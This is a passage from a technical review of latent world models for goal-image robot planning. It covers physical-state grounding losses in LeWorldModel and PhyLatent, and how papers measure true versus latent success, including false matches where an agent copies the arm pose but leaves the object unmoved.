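Most of the 2026 methods resemble that less successful version in that they add a prediction task during training but still compute the distance to the goal from the whole encoding. Hara and Suzuki adopted this approach after finding that encodings often captured the hand's position less precisely than their stacking task required. They train the encoder and predictor on exactly the quantities that the success criterion checks.

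For each such quantity k, they add a linear head W_k and minimise

L = L_wm + Σₖ (λₖ/dₖ) · [ mean ‖W_k z_t − p_t‖² + mean ‖W_k ẑ_t − p_t‖² ].

L_wm is the world model's usual loss, p_t is the true value of the quantity in frame t, dₖ is its number of dimensions, and λₖ sets its weight. The first term in the brackets applies the head to the encoder's output z_t, and the second applies it to the predictor's output ẑ_t. Both terms use the same head because the planner compares a predicted encoding with a goal image's encoding, so the two should store the quantity in the same form. The researchers discard the heads after training, so the planner works as before and needs no position labels.

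Each LeWorldModel variant attempted the same 2,000 trials per task as the baseline. A McNemar test then compares the two models using only the trials where one succeeded and the other failed. If one model alone succeeds in 160 trials and the other alone in 60, for example, the test calculates how likely a split at least that uneven would be by chance. The test accounts for random variation in the choice of trials but not in training, and each condition had only one training run.

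The table gives changes in success rate, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. In the coffee task, the robot must insert a pod into a coffee machine. The last row uses a frozen DINOv2 encoder and 1,000 trials.

| Task | Baseline success | Hand only | Object only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack | 30.1% | −1.30 | −0.40 | +5.05* |
| Coffee | 34.0% | 0.00 | +3.90* | −0.60 |
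| OGBench-Cube | 68.5% | +0.25 | +3.40* | +3.25* |
| Push-T | 91.5% | +2.00* | +0.20 | +3.50* |
| Stack, small DINOv2 | 32.0% | +7.10* | −7.70* | +4.20* |

On OGBench-Cube, the success criterion depends only on the cube, so training on the cube alone covers the whole criterion. Models trained on every quantity in the criterion never did significantly worse than the baseline. The size of the gain is uncertain, though, because three stacking models that differed only in their training seed gained 11.4, 3.7 and 1.4 points.

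The small overall changes on stacking combine large effects in opposite directions. In trials where the object had to move, training LeWorldModel on the hand alone cut success by 8.24 points, while training on the object alone raised it by 6.76. In trials where only the hand had to move, training on the hand alone raised success by 5.92 points, while training on the object alone cut it by 7.86. The frozen DINOv2 model trained on the object alone lost 19.83 points in these hand-only trials. Its baseline solved only 5.7% of the trials where the object had to move, so a small gain there couldn't make up for the loss.

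Training on the hand alone can therefore strengthen the tendency to copy the pose. In object-moving trials that both LeWorldModel versions failed, the hand ended 3.19 cm from its goal instead of 5.07 cm, but the object ended 11.07 cm away instead of 9.83 cm. Training on both quantities removed the harm, but most of the benefit came from trials that didn't require moving an object (+9.08 points, against a non-significant +1.18 in trials that did). On OGBench-Cube, training on the cube's position raised success from 49.7% to 55.1% when the cube had to move, which is more encouraging for the failure considered here.

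### Why a better readout need not improve the distance

Like the linear probes discussed earlier, a head can recover the puck's position even if that position barely affects the distance. The added loss can therefore make the encoding of the position more precise without making the distance more sensitive to a misplaced puck.

Hara and Suzuki found this gap between readout and success in practice. The stacking model trained only on the object also encoded the hand more precisely than the baseline did, with a median error of 1.96 cm versus 3.15 cm, but it was worse at bringing the hand to its goal.

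Ranking plans better didn't guarantee more success. The researchers mixed each demonstrated action sequence with 63 noisy copies and checked how often the planner's cost ranked the original in the top five. The baseline did this in 50% of trials and a model trained with a strong emphasis on the hand did it in 85%, but the second model succeeded slightly less often than the baseline. Noisy copies of a demonstration are probably easier to rank than the plans a search finds.

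Poor weighting may not fully explain this either. With a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder, training on the hand's position improved the readout but lowered success. The researchers tried rescaling every dimension of the encoding to equal variance and, in a separate test, measuring distance along the directions that the head used to read the hand's position. Neither restored success to the baseline. They don't know how their loss improves planning in the cases where it does.

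### PhyLatent and the full physical state

PhyLatent, the system that Zeng and colleagues built on LeWorldModel, trains on a much longer list of quantities. Its *state-grounding loss* also applies one shared head to encoded and predicted images:

L_state = MSE(H(Z), S) + MSE(H(Ẑ), S⁺),

where MSE is the mean squared error, Z and Ẑ are the encoded and predicted sequences, and S and S⁺ are the matching physical states. The head H is a small nonlinear network. On OGBench-Cube it has to recover 28 numbers, of which 9 describe the cube and the other 19 describe the arm and gripper.

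A *separation loss* addresses the predictor. From the same starting point, the program predicts the outcomes of two different action sequences. It adds a penalty of

max(0, min(γδ_a, m) − δ_z),

where δ_a is the difference between the actions, δ_z is the distance between the predicted outcomes, and γ and m are constants. With γ = 0.08, actions that differ by 5 should lead to predictions at least 0.4 apart, provided m is larger than that. If the predictions are only 0.3 apart, the penalty is 0.1. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the loss doesn't identify different actions that have the same physical outcome. It can also be satisfied by separating the predicted arm positions, whether or not the object moves differently.

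PhyLatent has three further losses, including the one for changes in appearance. The table compares its success rates with those of LeWorldModel, LeWorldModel with only the state-grounding loss added, and two methods that use no physical labels. Of those two, SMWM uses inverse dynamics, and Sub-JEPA relaxes LeWorldModel's requirement that encodings follow a Gaussian distribution.

| Model | OGBench-Cube | TwoRoom | Reacher | Push-T | Average |
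|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 69.7% | 83.2% | 82.3% | 84.5% | 79.9% |
| State grounding only | 80.7% | 96.3% | 67.2% | 82.8% | 81.8% |
| PhyLatent | 81.7% | 96.8% | 82.2% | 85.5% | 86.5% |
| SMWM | 83.7% | 100.0% | 73.2% | 85.8% | 85.7% |
| Sub-JEPA | 76.8% | 94.2% | 84.8% | 89.5% | 86.3% |

PhyLatent clearly improves on LeWorldModel in two tasks, but its average is barely higher than Sub-JEPA's, so these results don't show that physical labels are necessary. Zeng and colleagues tuned PhyLatent's loss weights by hand for each task, and the table covers only one trained model per method and task.

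The improvement on OGBench-Cube extends to trials where the cube has to move. In the quarter of trials with the longest cube movements, success rose from 26.67% to 60.00%. Better recovery of the cube's pose can't easily explain this, since the R² of a linear readout of that pose rose only from 0.779 to 0.789, compared with a rise from 0.654 to 0.982 for the gripper's pose.

State grounding alone hurt performance on Reacher, perhaps partly because its targets include joint velocities, which a single still image doesn't show. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, avoided this problem by recovering the physical state from two consecutive encodings, and combined this with inverse dynamics. Averaged over three training runs, adding the physical-state labels raised success from 94% to 100% on TwoRoom, 63% to 85%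 on Reacher, 83% to 98% on Push-T and 85% to 87% on OGBench-Cube. The gain was smallest on OGBench-Cube, the only task with a robot arm and a separate object.

An apparent benefit can also come from extra training. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, trained released LeWorldModel checkpoints for five more epochs, with and without a head that predicts the physical state. On TwoRoom, one-step prediction error fell by 91.8% with the head and 93.1% without it. Planning success didn't differ clearly on any of three tasks. This is a weaker test than training with the head from the start, because the encoder was already trained and the learning rate was low. Hara and Suzuki gave their baselines the same number of epochs, so extra training can't explain their gains. Zeng and colleagues compared PhyLatent with released LeWorldModel checkpoints,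 so extra training could explain PhyLatent's gains.

### Who decides what matters

To train an encoder on physical quantities, someone has to choose the quantities and obtain their values for the training images. This brings back some of the specification work that goal images were meant to avoid, although the user can still give the goal as a picture after training.

Hara and Suzuki reply that the success criterion determines which values to use, and that the training data already contain them. This holds well in simulation, where the program that draws the images also stores every position. It holds less well for demonstrations on real robots, where joint sensors easily give the hand's position but, as Hara and Suzuki acknowledge, object positions require motion capture or a separate estimator. Hand labels are therefore the easiest to collect, but they made LeWorldModel worse at moving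 objects in the stacking task. With the small DINOv2 encoder, they improved both kinds of trial.

An object detector can reduce the work of training an encoder on what the task depends on. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) train the encoding to preserve the bounding boxes of chosen objects, which can come from a simulator, a detector or a tracker. In their test game, the agent has to steer one ball past another that moves on its own. LeWorldModel's latent distance had a correlation of 0.40 with the difference in the free ball's position, but about zero with the difference in the controlled ball's position. They report that the added training substantially improved planning. A person still has to decide which objects need boxes.

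An encoder trained to follow the success criterion also picks up the criterion's faults. Push-T combines the position errors of the pusher and the block into one number, and in the baseline's trials the pusher typically accounted for 86% of the squared total. Training on the pusher alone raised official success by 2 points but barely changed how often the block passed a separate test of its position and angle (93.3% to 93.4%). Some criteria, such as whether the gripper is holding an object, provide no obvious quantity for the encoder to recover.

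The same training should still help if the new goal is to move the puck to a different spot, because the head learns to recover the puck's position wherever it is. One choice of quantities can therefore serve many goals, whereas a designated pixel has to be marked again for each task. But if the new goal is to turn a cup's handle towards the wall, training on the cup's position doesn't guarantee that the encoding will contain its angle.

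Quantities left off the list can even become harder to recover. When Hara and Suzuki trained on the hand alone, the median readout error for the cube at the base of the stack rose from 0.96 to 3.49 cm, and the share of images with an error above the 4 cm tolerance rose from 3% to 43%. A user who later asked that model to move the base cube would be worse off than with the original encoder, at least by this measure. Lee and colleagues also warn that badly chosen factors could leave an agent blind to parts of its surroundings. With their method, adding a factor requires new comparisons and retraining the encoder, so a new goal photograph alone is no longer enough.

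## How papers report latent and true success

To show whether a remedy stops an agent from merely copying the arm pose, a paper must report a score that would reveal that failure. Some papers on image goals plot the latent distance itself, others measure physical distances, and most recent ones give a success rate.

### Three ways of scoring RIG

Nair and colleagues used three kinds of score for RIG. One was the final distance from the goal in simulation, where they knew the true positions. The encoder isn't used to compute this distance, so an agent can't improve the score by exploiting the encoder. But they counted the arm as one of the objects, so the score can hide how far the puck ended up from its goal.

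Suppose an untrained agent leaves the hand 12 cm from its place in the goal image and the puck 15 cm from its target, and the score adds the two errors.

| Agent (illustrative) | Hand error | Puck error | Summed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12 cm | 15 cm | 27 cm |
| Learns to copy the arm pose | 1 cm | 15 cm | 16 cm |
| Learns to push the puck | 12 cm | 4 cm | 16 cm |

The summed error falls by 41% for both trained agents, so a reader who sees only the sum can't tell that the first has made no progress with the puck.

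RIG's simulated results probably don't show this failure. RIG performed nearly as well as an agent trained on the true positions of the hand and puck, whose reward depended on where the puck ended up. But the curves alone don't settle the question, because they don't separate hand error from puck error.

On the real robot, the researchers couldn't track the puck during training, so their learning curve for pushing shows only the latent reward, which rises steadily over about 25,000 steps. A policy learning to copy the arm pose would also produce a rising curve, so this plot gives no evidence about the puck.

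The evidence comes from the separate test mentioned earlier, in which the puck's final position was measured by hand over 15 episodes. The average error was 4.5 cm for RIG (standard deviation 2.5 cm) and 14.9 cm for the pixel-based baseline (5.4 cm), so RIG's rising reward did end in a policy that usually brought the puck near its target. The measurement covers only the finished policy, so it can't show whether the latent reward and the puck's true position ever diverged during training. It also doesn't include the puck's starting distance, so the baseline may have made no progress if the puck typically started about 15 cm from its target, or moved it halfway there if it started 30 cm away.

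Wang and colleagues scored ROLL and Skew-Fit only by the object's distance from its goal position. Copying the arm pose doesn't improve this score, but a robot that matched the pictured pose and ignored the puck can score the same as one that wandered about. The paper's text and example images show which happened. Detecting the copied pose from numbers would require the arm's error as well as the object's.

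### What Skew-Fit and DISCERN report

Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019), in *Skew-Fit*, also used true distances in simulation. They drew test goals evenly from all valid states and measured the agent's final distance from each one, such as the distance between an object and its target. In a task where an arm lifts a ball, they also counted how often each agent picked up the ball during practice. The pickup rate hardly rose after the first 100,000 steps with the competing methods, but it rose significantly with Skew-Fit. This count is useful because an agent that only copies arm poses will rarely lift anything, even if its latent reward is high.

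Skew-Fit was tested on a real door, with no easy way to measure the door's angle. Every seven and a half minutes of practice, the policy was tested on five goal images, and success was judged by eye from whether the last view showed the door at the right angle. Skew-Fit reached a 95% success rate. A person's judgement is less precise than a sensor, but it doesn't depend on the VAE that supplied the reward, so it is better evidence of true success than a latent reward curve.

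These good results are consistent with the failure that Wang and colleagues later found on the hurdle tasks, because an agent that matches the hand's position at a door will usually move the door too.

*Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues, 2018) gives a more detailed report on an earlier system, DISCERN. The agent practises reaching images from its own past experience. After each attempt, a second network receives the final image and learns to pick the true goal from among decoys. This training produces an embedding, and the agent's reward is the cosine similarity between the final and goal images in that embedding, with negative values set to zero.

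The researchers judged success by the true state. In two Atari games, the player's character had to finish within 10% of the playable area's width and height from its goal position. In simulated control tasks, they applied the same 10% rule to every part of the physical state that the agent could control. They tested 100 of these goals, with 20 attempts at each.

The DISCERN paper then reported each quantity separately, which showed that the agent could copy the goal's pose without matching the rest of the state. In the finger task, where a jointed finger can spin a freely rotating piece by touching it, DISCERN learned to match the finger's pose reliably but ignored the other parts of the state. In cartpole, where a moving cart carries a hinged pole, it matched the cart's position but not the pole's angle. An overall success rate would count both policies as failures without showing that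 the agent had learned to control its own body.

The breakdown also helps when every method has a low success rate. On a task with a simulated manipulator arm, no method succeeded often enough to be worth plotting, so the researchers left the task out of the main charts. Their appendix shows that DISCERN had still learned to control several parts of the arm's state.

Warde-Farley and colleagues averaged the final frames of 30 attempts in a three-dimensional maze, and didn't give a success rate. The averaged frames showed that the agent had learned to reproduce the approximate position of the wall and horizon in the goal image, but not the location and viewpoint from which the image was taken.

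A 10% tolerance is fairly loose for a single quantity. If the goal value and the final value were drawn evenly at random from the full range, they would match 19% of the time. Two independent quantities would both match about 4% of the time. The control tasks' goals came from 25 random steps after the start, so an agent that did nothing might match more often than these rates. A reader therefore needs an inactive agent's score before treating a partly successful row in such a chart as learned control.

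### What counts as success in current tests

Papers on latent world models mostly report success rates, which depend on the success criterion, when it is applied, and how far away the goals are.

In Push-T's usual criterion, the combined position error of the pusher and the block must satisfy

√(pusher error² + block error²) < 20.

Unlike the summed distance in the example, this threshold can't count a robot as successful if it leaves the block far away, because an episode fails if either error reaches 20. But it doesn't show how accurate each part is, since an episode can pass with a pusher error of 5 and a block error of 19, or the reverse.

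In Hara and Suzuki's trials, LeWorldModel passed the official test 91.5% of the time. They also checked the block and the pusher separately. The block was within 15 units and 20 degrees of its target in 93.3% of trials, but the pusher was within 10 units of its target in only 23.5%. The official rate is therefore a poor measure of how precisely the model places the pusher. The figures don't show that the model handles the block better than the pusher, because the separate limits aren't equally strict.

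Papers also differ in when they check for success. Hara and Suzuki run each trial for up to 50 steps and stop it as a success once it meets the criterion. Zhang and Li run their Push-T, PointMaze and Wall episodes for 30 steps and check only the last one. An agent that pushes the block through its target and out the other side succeeds under the first rule but fails under the second. Comparing the 91.5% for LeWorldModel with the 68.1% that Zhang and Li report for JEPA-WM on Push-T therefore doesn't show which model is better.

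The any-step rule also gives less information about the latent distance. An agent may pass through a successful state even though its latent distance doesn't indicate that the task is done. If the trial ends there, the result doesn't show whether the planner would have kept the agent in that state, and agents do sometimes leave. In Hara and Suzuki's coffee task, the hand came close to its goal and then moved away in 44% of the failed trials that required only hand movement.

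Most tests place the goal 25 steps ahead in a recorded episode. Hara and Suzuki point out that this has the advantage of ruling out unreachable goals as an explanation for failure, since the demonstrator covered the distance in 25 steps. But objects often move only a short distance in that time. In 1,296 of their 2,000 coffee trials, the pod started within 4 cm of its goal position. In 862 of the 2,000 Push-T trials, the block started within 20 units of its goal position, although it might still have to turn.

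Success rates from such trials can look respectable even if the robot rarely moves an object. The stacking model with a small frozen DINOv2 encoder is the clearest case. It succeeded in 32.0% of trials overall, but the rate was 61.2% when the task required only hand movement and 5.7% when it required moving the object. A model that had learned little more than to copy the hand's position would score about the same.

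### Trials that succeed before the robot moves

When the goal is close, some trials meet the success criterion at the start, so Hara and Suzuki chose a hand tolerance of 2 cm instead of 4 cm for their stacking and coffee tasks.

To check whether the criterion would accept unrelated states, they also drew 200 states from other episodes for each of the 2,000 goals and counted how many passed.

| Task | Successful at the start, 4 cm hand tolerance | Successful at the start, 2 cm | Unrelated states accepted, 2 cm |
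|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 5.4% | 1.7% | 0.15% |
| Coffee | 22.4% | 9.0% | 4.7% |

The coffee task remains the easier one to pass by accident. Checking only the pod's position would accept 24.6% of unrelated states, presumably because the pod ends up inside the machine in every episode. In this task, the goal is identified mostly by the hand's position, so the hand tolerance must be strict even for a user who cares mainly about the pod.

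The effect is much larger on OGBench-Cube, which has no condition on the hand. Cube trials that were already successful at the start account for about 37 percentage points of LeWorldModel's 68.5% success rate, so the robot's actions produced only about 31. Sommer and Schilling's do-nothing score for the same task was higher, at 56.0%, probably because the studies drew different starting states and goals. A paper has to compute its do-nothing score on its own episodes rather than reuse another paper's score.

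### One set of weights, 84% or 14%

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, a 2026 reproduction of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, measures how much evaluation choices matter. The original LeWorldModel paper reported that the agent reached about 87% of its goals. Its appendix describes goals 100 steps ahead and a limit of 150 steps, but the released configuration file specifies goals 25 steps ahead and a limit of 50.

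The reproduction ran the released weights for 50 episodes under each protocol. The agent reached 84% of the goals with the configuration file's settings and 14% with the appendix's. Only the first result is consistent with the reported 87%, so that figure probably came from the configuration file's settings. Random actions reached 18% of the goals on the same 25-step episodes.

In another test, the reproduction kept the 50 episodes from the 25-step test but replaced each goal with the target that the data-collecting policy had been pursuing in that episode. Success fell from 84% to 8%, even though the agent had three times as many steps. The agent's average distance to the goal fell from 46 to 25 units with the nearer goals, but only from about 136 to 133 units with the recorded targets.

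The choice of protocol can also change which model looks best. The table adds two checkpoints trained as part of the reproduction. Prediction error is measured one step ahead, relative to a baseline that assumes nothing moves.

| Checkpoint | Prediction error | Goals 25 steps ahead, 50-step limit | Goals 100 steps ahead, 50-step limit | Goals 100 steps ahead, 150-step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
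| Reproduction, corrected training | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| LeWorldModel's released weights | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Reproduction, earlier training | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |

Checkpoints with better predictions succeed more often on near goals, but the checkpoint with the worst predictions is by far the best on distant goals. Someone who tested only the usual 25-step goals would pick the wrong checkpoint for long routes.

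The order on near goals is uncertain. With 50 episodes, the 95% interval for the released weights is 71.5% to 91.7%, and the gap between 94% and 84% is only five episodes. The reversal on distant goals is much too large to be explained by the number of episodes, but it could reflect variation between training runs, since each checkpoint comes from a single run.

The reproduction attributes the low scores on distant goals to the dataset. Recorded episodes stop after 101 frames, so only those that ran to the limit can supply a goal 100 steps ahead. In 98.5% of these, the data-collecting policy had failed to reach its target. These goals are unusual but not too hard. Singh later found that the corrected checkpoint reached 98% of the same kind of goal when a temporal distance replaced the latent distance as the planning cost. The latent distance therefore explains that checkpoint's low score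 better than the dataset does.

The reproduction also shows that final distances can reveal an error that the success rate doesn't. In an early test, the program gave LeWorldModel's released weights actions at the wrong scale, and the success rate was 46%. The run finished normally and passed all the automatic checks. The error was found because 22 of the 27 failed episodes ended farther from the goal than they had started, which suggested that the model was underestimating how far each action would move the agent.

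TwoRoom has no object, so none of these figures measures the copied pose. In tasks with objects, success rates also depend on the choice of goal and step limit, and on whether the object had to move.

### Measuring the latent distance directly

A success rate depends on the encoder, the distance, the predictor, the search and the replanning, so it can be high even when the distance is poor. In Zhang and Li's PointMaze results, for example, success was about 90% despite an unreliable score. A low rate is just as hard to interpret, because the search may have failed even though the distance was accurate.

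Researchers now use four measures that test the distance more directly.

**Correlation with true distance.** Researchers encode many images and compare latent distances with physical ones, as Wang and colleagues did in their plots for ROLL. A single coefficient can obscure differences between short and long distances. Singh's overall correlation on TwoRoom was 0.43, but it was 0.67 for positions less than 20 units apart and at most 0.18 in every band beyond that.

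Singh also compared this measure with planning success on four checkpoints, using rank correlation, which considers only the order of the distances.

| Checkpoint | Rank correlation with true distance | Goals reached, 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction, earlier training | 0.87 | 80% |
| Reproduction, first training run | 0.85 | 66% |
| Reproduction, corrected training | 0.45 | 26% |
| LeWorldModel's released weights | 0.42 | 14% |

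The two columns rank the checkpoints in the same order, which would happen by chance one time in 24. This is some evidence for the measure, but it isn't conclusive because the checkpoints also differ in several training settings. In a task with an object, the true distance should include only the object's distance from its goal position. If it also includes the arm's distance, a latent distance that tracks only the arm can still correlate highly with it.

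Ranking accuracy is how often the latent distance puts two states in the right order. It is more informative about planning than a correlation is, because a planner only has to rank outcomes. The result again depends on whether researchers measure progress over the whole scene or for the object alone, as Sakib and colleagues' Push-T figures showed.

The exchange rate shows directly whether the arm affects the embedding more than the object does. Measuring it requires no planning, but it does require a simulator or a careful set of photographs in which only the arm or only the object moves.

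**Regret on executed candidates.** Of the four measures, Zhang and Li's normalised regret is the closest to the planner's decisions. It is also the most demanding, because researchers have to execute every candidate plan in a resettable simulator.

Zhang and Li recommend reporting the usual success rate alongside a direct measure of ranking and the success rate without replanning. The rate without replanning requires no new equipment and shows how much the planner depends on correcting itself. A direct measure can't replace the success rate, because more accurate ranking doesn't guarantee more success. Zhang and Li's new score for PointMaze and the one they trained for Push-T both ranked fixed sets of plans more accurately, but neither raised the success rate.

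### Counting the false matches

None of these four measures gives the number of runs that end in a false positive. To count them, researchers have to encode the real final image of each run, compare its latent distance with a threshold ε, and check the true criterion as well. They could set ε from known successes, for example at the value that accepts 95% of them. The share of latent matches that fail is then

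(failed runs with latent distance below ε) ÷ (all runs with latent distance below ε).

Suppose a robot succeeds in 50 of 100 runs. Its final latent distance is below ε in 60 runs, of which 45 are successes and 15 are failures, so 25% of the runs below ε failed. The other 35 failures ended far from the goal embedding, and the search or the policy may have caused them. A second robot could also succeed in 50 runs but have all 50 of its failures below ε. The success rates are identical, but the second robot's encoder or distance needs attention, while the first robot's failures have mixed causes.

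The share of false matches depends on ε, so a report should state how the researchers chose ε or give the share for several values. The share also covers only the runs the robot produced, and a robot that trains longer on the same latent reward may find more false matches.

An agent that copies only the arm's pose from the goal can be recognised in such figures by a small arm error, a small final latent distance, and an object error close to its starting value. The following table combines the practices described above and is not a published standard.

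| What to report | What it reveals | Closest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Arm error and object error separately, at the start and end of each run | Whether the object moved towards its target or only the arm did | Warde-Farley and colleagues report each part of the state; Hara and Suzuki separate trials in which the object has to move |
| Latent distance of the real final image from the goal image | Whether a failed run had matched the goal embedding | Zhang and Li score real outcomes in the simulator |
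| Share of latent matches that fail, with the threshold used | How often a small latent distance is wrong | The 2018 robot test by Nair and colleagues had both kinds of measurement but didn't pair them run by run |
| Score of a robot that does nothing, on the same episodes | How much of the success rate required any action | Hara and Suzuki count trials that succeed at the start |

Most of this is easy in simulation, where the program already stores every position. On a real robot, the object's position is the hard part to measure, but a tape measure and 15 test runs were enough to show that RIG had learned to move the puck.
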